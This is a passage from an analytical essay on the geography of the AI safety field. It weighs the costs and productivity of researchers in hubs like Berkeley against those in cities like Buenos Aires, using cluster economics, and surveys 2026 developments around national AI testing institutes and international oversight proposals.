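The best-documented gain from emigration within the field is that some emigrants return or keep working for groups at home. The clearest examples are Jan Kulveit, who returned from Oxford to Prague, and Cecil Abungu, who has worked for ILINA from Cambridge. There are too few such cases to say how common they are, and there is no comparable record of emigrants sending money to safety groups at home. The Cape Town fellowship found its foreign mentors through the Cooperative AI Foundation's network rather than a South African diaspora.

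The evidence of losses is equally anecdotal, but they seem to depend on who leaves. A researcher in a city with no safety employer would probably have taken an ordinary software job, so the local field loses little if they move to London. An organiser is harder to replace. ENAIS, for instance, had to replace Gaspar while it was short of money.

Hubs can also lose organisers to remote jobs. A Californian non-profit could offer a director of the Buenos Aires hub twice the local salary and still spend less than it would on hiring in California. The hub would then lose its director even though they still lived in Buenos Aires. Matching part of such an offer might be a good use of a donor's money. A year at the hub's senior rate costs $36,000, little more than a third of what Trump wanted an American employer to pay for one visa.

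## Does it matter where the field is? Arguments and evidence

A donor's choice between paying an organiser to stay in Buenos Aires and paying a researcher to move to Berkeley depends partly on how much people achieve in each place. A researcher in Berkeley may hear over lunch that another team has tried an idea and failed, months before anyone publishes. A founder who needs an interpretability specialist can interview several in a week. The people who make grants and control access to unreleased models also live nearby, so they can judge a newcomer in person.

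Little AI safety funding leaves the United States and Britain. This doesn't show that people in the hubs do better work, because funders may prefer people they have met.

### The measured gain from closeness

Economists often describe the benefit of a cluster with a short formula:

output per person = A × S^σ

S is the number of people in the cluster, and A covers everything else that affects their output, such as talent and equipment. The exponent σ (sigma) is the elasticity, roughly the percentage by which output per person rises when the cluster grows by 1%. Doubling the cluster multiplies output per person by 2^σ, so size makes no difference if σ is zero.

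Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, estimated σ from the patents of 109,846 American inventors. His main estimate was about 0.07, which implies that an inventor would produce about 5% more patents a year in a cluster twice as large (2^0.07 ≈ 1.05) and about 17% more in one ten times as large. He also found that 69% of American computer science inventors were in the field's ten largest clusters, so AI safety's concentration is not unusual for a technical field.

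A serious problem with the estimate is that talented inventors may move to large clusters, which would produce the same pattern even if being near other inventors did nothing for them. Moretti tried to rule this out by comparing inventors' output before and after they moved, and by using an instrumental variable to isolate changes in cluster size unrelated to how good the inventors are.

The economist Michael Wiebe reran the analysis and describes ten problems with it in *Moretti replication published in AER*. The before-and-after comparison used the wrong statistical model, and the instrumental variable contained a coding error. When he fixed both, neither test supported a causal effect, as he explains in a blog post, *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026). Moretti's code also produced a slightly different dataset every time it ran, according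 to the appendix to Wiebe's comment. The journal that published the original paper accepted the criticism. The evidence is now compatible with a σ of zero as well as with 0.07, so Wiebe's work does not prove that closeness is useless.

Even a reliable figure for inventors might not apply to safety researchers. A safety team may produce a test, a warning or a paragraph in a law rather than a patent that a company can own, and one finding that stops a dangerous release could be worth more than hundreds of routine ones. The patents in Moretti's data also date from 1971 to 2007, before researchers could easily hold video calls or read each other's unfinished ideas on a forum. Both changes probably make distance matter less. But AI safety has a lot of unpublished knowledge, which should make closeness more valuable, and the finding that remote teams produce fewer breakthroughs also suggests that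 closeness helps.

It is also unclear whom to count in S. A safety researcher in Tübingen has few colleagues in AI safety but many in machine learning. If machine learning researchers count, Paris and Bengaluru are already large clusters.

### Shared blind spots

People who work and socialise together may also make the same mistakes. This is hard to test, because nobody has a list of what the field has overlooked. Indirect prompt injection, now one of the main worries about AI agents, is a suggestive case. Sahar Abdelnabi and her colleagues identified the attack while she was at a security research centre in Saarbrücken, far from either hub. But her discipline, rather than her location, may explain the discovery, since a security researcher in Berkeley could have had the same idea.

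Distance doesn't guarantee independent thinking either. The Buenos Aires hub teaches a course written in London, and AI Safety Hub Nigeria prepares people for a fellowship that began in Berkeley. Groups like these can adopt the assumptions of London and the Bay Area along with their reading lists. Disagreement seems more likely where people come from another field or have a pressing local problem, as Taiwan's fact-checkers do.

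### Ties to the AI companies

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's most important donors, both invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. Staff move between safety organisations and the companies, and some MATS alumni have gone on to work on making AI more capable. The journalism also has links to the same donors, since Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which covers AI policy.

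These ties could make people reluctant to criticise the companies, though there is little direct evidence that they have changed anyone's findings. Moving the field elsewhere would not remove these ties, because the money would come from the same donors. Jaan Tallinn, for example, is Estonian but invested in a San Francisco company.

People close to the AI companies can also see things that outsiders cannot. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused them of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), Norway's prime minister said that he and Finland's president had started their initiative in response to concerns raised by people at AI companies.

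Some outsiders distrust the companies' warnings. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a red flag, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He feared that a few Silicon Valley firms would set the standard and shut out competitors. Cohere would be one of those competitors, so Gomez has an interest too.

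### One government's politics

A government can quickly weaken a safety body, as happened to the American testing centre. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, apparently in part because the administration was hostile to Anthropic. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Burns's successor left after a few months.

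By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent director. Two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026) that the White House had asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials will alter or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

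The British institute kept working in the meantime. Transformer points out that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from the American centre. This is good evidence for having capable testers in more than one country, although the British institute has far more staff and money.

But Britain depends on Washington too. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American officials had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from examining Claude Mythos 5.1, and that the White House reversed its decision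 in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

Having institutes in several countries therefore protects salaries, expertise and the freedom to publish, but it does much less to protect access to unreleased models, because most of the companies that build them are subject to the same government.

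### Lawmakers and people who cannot move

Another argument for spreading the field is that lawmakers need experts nearby. The EU, Germany and Australia have all made important decisions about AI since 2023, and local groups took part in each case. Their effect on the results is harder to show. The best evidence comes from Brussels, where critics won concessions on the Code of Practice.

Specialists can fly in to testify at a hearing, but this works less well for the months of drafting, when officials call people they already know, read long documents in their own language and need comments within days. For drafting, a competent expert in the same city is probably more useful than a brilliant one in California.

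The field also leaves talent unused. The Cape Town fellowship and India's safety grants rejected nearly everyone who applied, but applications measure interest rather than ability, and some of those people would have applied to programmes in the hubs anyway. The argument is stronger for people in mid-career. An experienced engineer with children at school and a partner with a job often can't move to Berkeley the way a 24-year-old can. People in the field say it is short of experienced managers, yet most of its jobs would require such people to move their families.

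### A comparison in numbers

A donor with $240,000 to spend in a year could fund one researcher in Berkeley, including taxes, office space and computing. In Buenos Aires, the local hub's rate for a senior employee is $36,000. Adding $24,000 for employment costs, an office, computing and a supervisor's time brings the total to $60,000, so the same money would fund four people.

If the Bay Area has 400 people in the field, Buenos Aires has ten, and σ is 0.07, then a person in Buenos Aires achieves (10/400)^0.07, or about 77%, of what the same person would achieve in Berkeley. Four people in Buenos Aires together achieve 4 × 0.77, or about 3.1 times as much as one in Berkeley. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

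| Assumptions | Four people in Buenos Aires | One person in Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.07, people equally able and well supported | 3.1 | 1 |
| Closeness makes no difference (σ = 0) | 4.0 | 1 |
| Closeness matters twice as much (σ = 0.14) | 2.4 | 1 |
| σ = 0.07, each does half as well for other reasons | 1.5 | 1 |
| σ = 0.07, each does a quarter as well for other reasons | 0.8 | 1 |
| As above, and the Berkeley researcher had an even chance of finding another funder | 0.8 | 0.5 |

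The size of σ hardly affects the choice. It would have to be about 0.38, more than five times Moretti's estimate, to favor the Berkeley researcher on its own. The choice depends on the "other reasons", which include ability, the quality of supervision, and access to unreleased models and the people who build them. If these make each person in Buenos Aires less than about a third as productive as the one in Berkeley, the donor should choose Berkeley, unless somebody else would probably have paid for that researcher anyway.

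This is the old disagreement about whether only the best newcomers matter. A donor who believes that one exceptional researcher achieves more than ten good ones will choose the place that has that person, which today is usually a hub. There is little evidence on how good people outside the hubs are. The Latin American teams' good results at Apart's hackathon are encouraging, but a weekend of work is weak evidence of what people could do in a year.

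Low wages are an argument for funding work in Buenos Aires or Nairobi rather than Zurich. If $240,000 paid for only one and a half people in Zurich, they would achieve about 1.2 times as much as the Berkeley researcher under the first set of assumptions. They would achieve less than the Berkeley researcher if other disadvantages cut their output by more than about 14%. Grants in expensive European cities therefore need another justification, such as a strong university or closeness to lawmakers.

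### Whether new hubs draw people away

Some people in the field worry that a new hub will keep people at home who would have done more in London or the Bay Area. As a rough estimate under the same assumptions, someone who stays in a small city instead of moving to Berkeley produces about 23% less. Someone who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety adds 77% of a Berkeley researcher's output. One newcomer therefore makes up for the output lost when about three people stay.

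The balance is less favourable if people outside the main hubs do half as well for other reasons. Each person who stays then produces 61% less than a Berkeley researcher, and each newcomer adds only 39% of a Berkeley researcher's output, so a local hub needs about 1.6 newcomers to make up for each person it keeps.

Nobody has counted either group, but most of the known moves went in the other direction, such as the Center on Long-Term Risk's move to London and the TAIS conference's to Oxford. Singapore's hub began with people who already lived there, so it doesn't seem to have drawn people away from London.

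A more practical objection is that good organisers are scarce, and someone who could run an office in a new city could often do something else useful. An office that nobody uses also wastes money. But people may never form a community without somewhere to meet. A funder could look for other cities that, like Singapore, already have a community, instead of trying to create one.

### Countries without frontier companies

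Most of the countries where these smaller groups work have no company that builds frontier models. If their governments can't influence how AI develops, local expertise is worth much less, however cheap it is.

The EU has the most power, because companies want to sell there. Its AI Office can demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Small member states can prompt the EU to act, because national market surveillance authorities may ask the Commission to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #99*. An official in Tallinn or Lisbon who understands these models could therefore start a case that companies would have to take seriously. This is a reason to have experts in national capitals as well as Brussels.

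Governments can also pay for research. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's non-profit in Montreal, which aims to build AI that is trustworthy by design (CityNews). Canada's share is $150 million, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Even if these are Canadian dollars, the total is several times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its grantees that year. This is the largest test so far of whether a safety laboratory can grow outside the two main hubs, but LawZero still has to show that its approach works as well as the companies' models do.

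#### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September 2026 Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a one-page appeal during the United Nations General Assembly. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It asks for three things:

- Companies should test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
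- Governments should agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when models cross certain thresholds of ability.

Twenty countries signed at first. Some press reports said 22, which was the number of signatures, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and so did the president of the European Commission. Another country had joined by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The first signatories included Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Germany, which all have local AI safety groups. They did not include India, Japan, South Korea or any Latin American country.

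Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Stubb preferred the same model but wanted to keep other options open, so that nobody would reject the idea just because it belonged to the UN (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman"*, which relays Politico's interview).

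The comparison with the IAEA is limited because its inspectors can measure uranium, whereas a stolen model can be copied in hours. An inspectorate might do better to monitor training than finished models, because large data centres are easier to find than files. The call does not address this. It is not binding, and it leaves the thresholds and testing rules to later negotiations (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

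The greater weakness is that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. The day after the launch, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. An inspectorate would have almost nothing to inspect if it could not enter American or Chinese laboratories.

Nuclear history is somewhat encouraging. Ireland, which had no nuclear weapons, campaigned at the UN from 1958 for an agreement to stop their spread. The General Assembly adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. But the treaty became possible because the United States and the Soviet Union both decided they wanted it. Ireland could put the idea on the agenda and keep it there, and Finland and Norway may be able to do the same for AI.

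Støre also hoped that the G7 and the G20 would take up the subject, since they are smaller and more focused than the UN. Britain plans to make standards for frontier AI the main theme of its G20 presidency. In November five of the first signatories also joined France's Paris Call, which companies had signed but which, in CeSIA's view, had no means of enforcement.

#### Canada's technology stability board

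Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, proposed a different model in mid-September. His "technology stability board" would resemble the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired and which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to monitor risks to the financial system and make recommendations, which have no legal force until the members' own regulators apply them.

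Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the new board would evaluate models before their release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This would go further than the financial board it is modelled on, which does not inspect banks itself.

A board of this kind is easier to start than an IAEA for AI because it needs no treaty, and a government that dislikes the UN might still join. But the financial version works through regulators that already have power over banks. The EU has such a regulator for AI and Australia plans one. The United States, where the board's recommendations would matter most, relies mainly on a voluntary pact with its largest companies, so the recommendations would have the least effect there.

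Canada could still gain something without American participation. If the EU, Australia, Canada and Britain accepted each other's test results, a company would only have to pass one set of tests to sell in all of them, and it would find those combined markets hard to give up. The board would also need people who can test frontier models. Members that had not trained any testers would have to borrow them from the British institute or leave the judgements to others, much as Kenya's reviewers checked answers in tests that Singapore ran.

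On 3 December Solomon, Canada's AI minister, told reporters that the world needed the global safety board "very quickly", but he did not say whether it would be created (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)). Carney's government had been discussing it with the G7 since September. The natural American member would be the Commerce Department's weakened testing centre.
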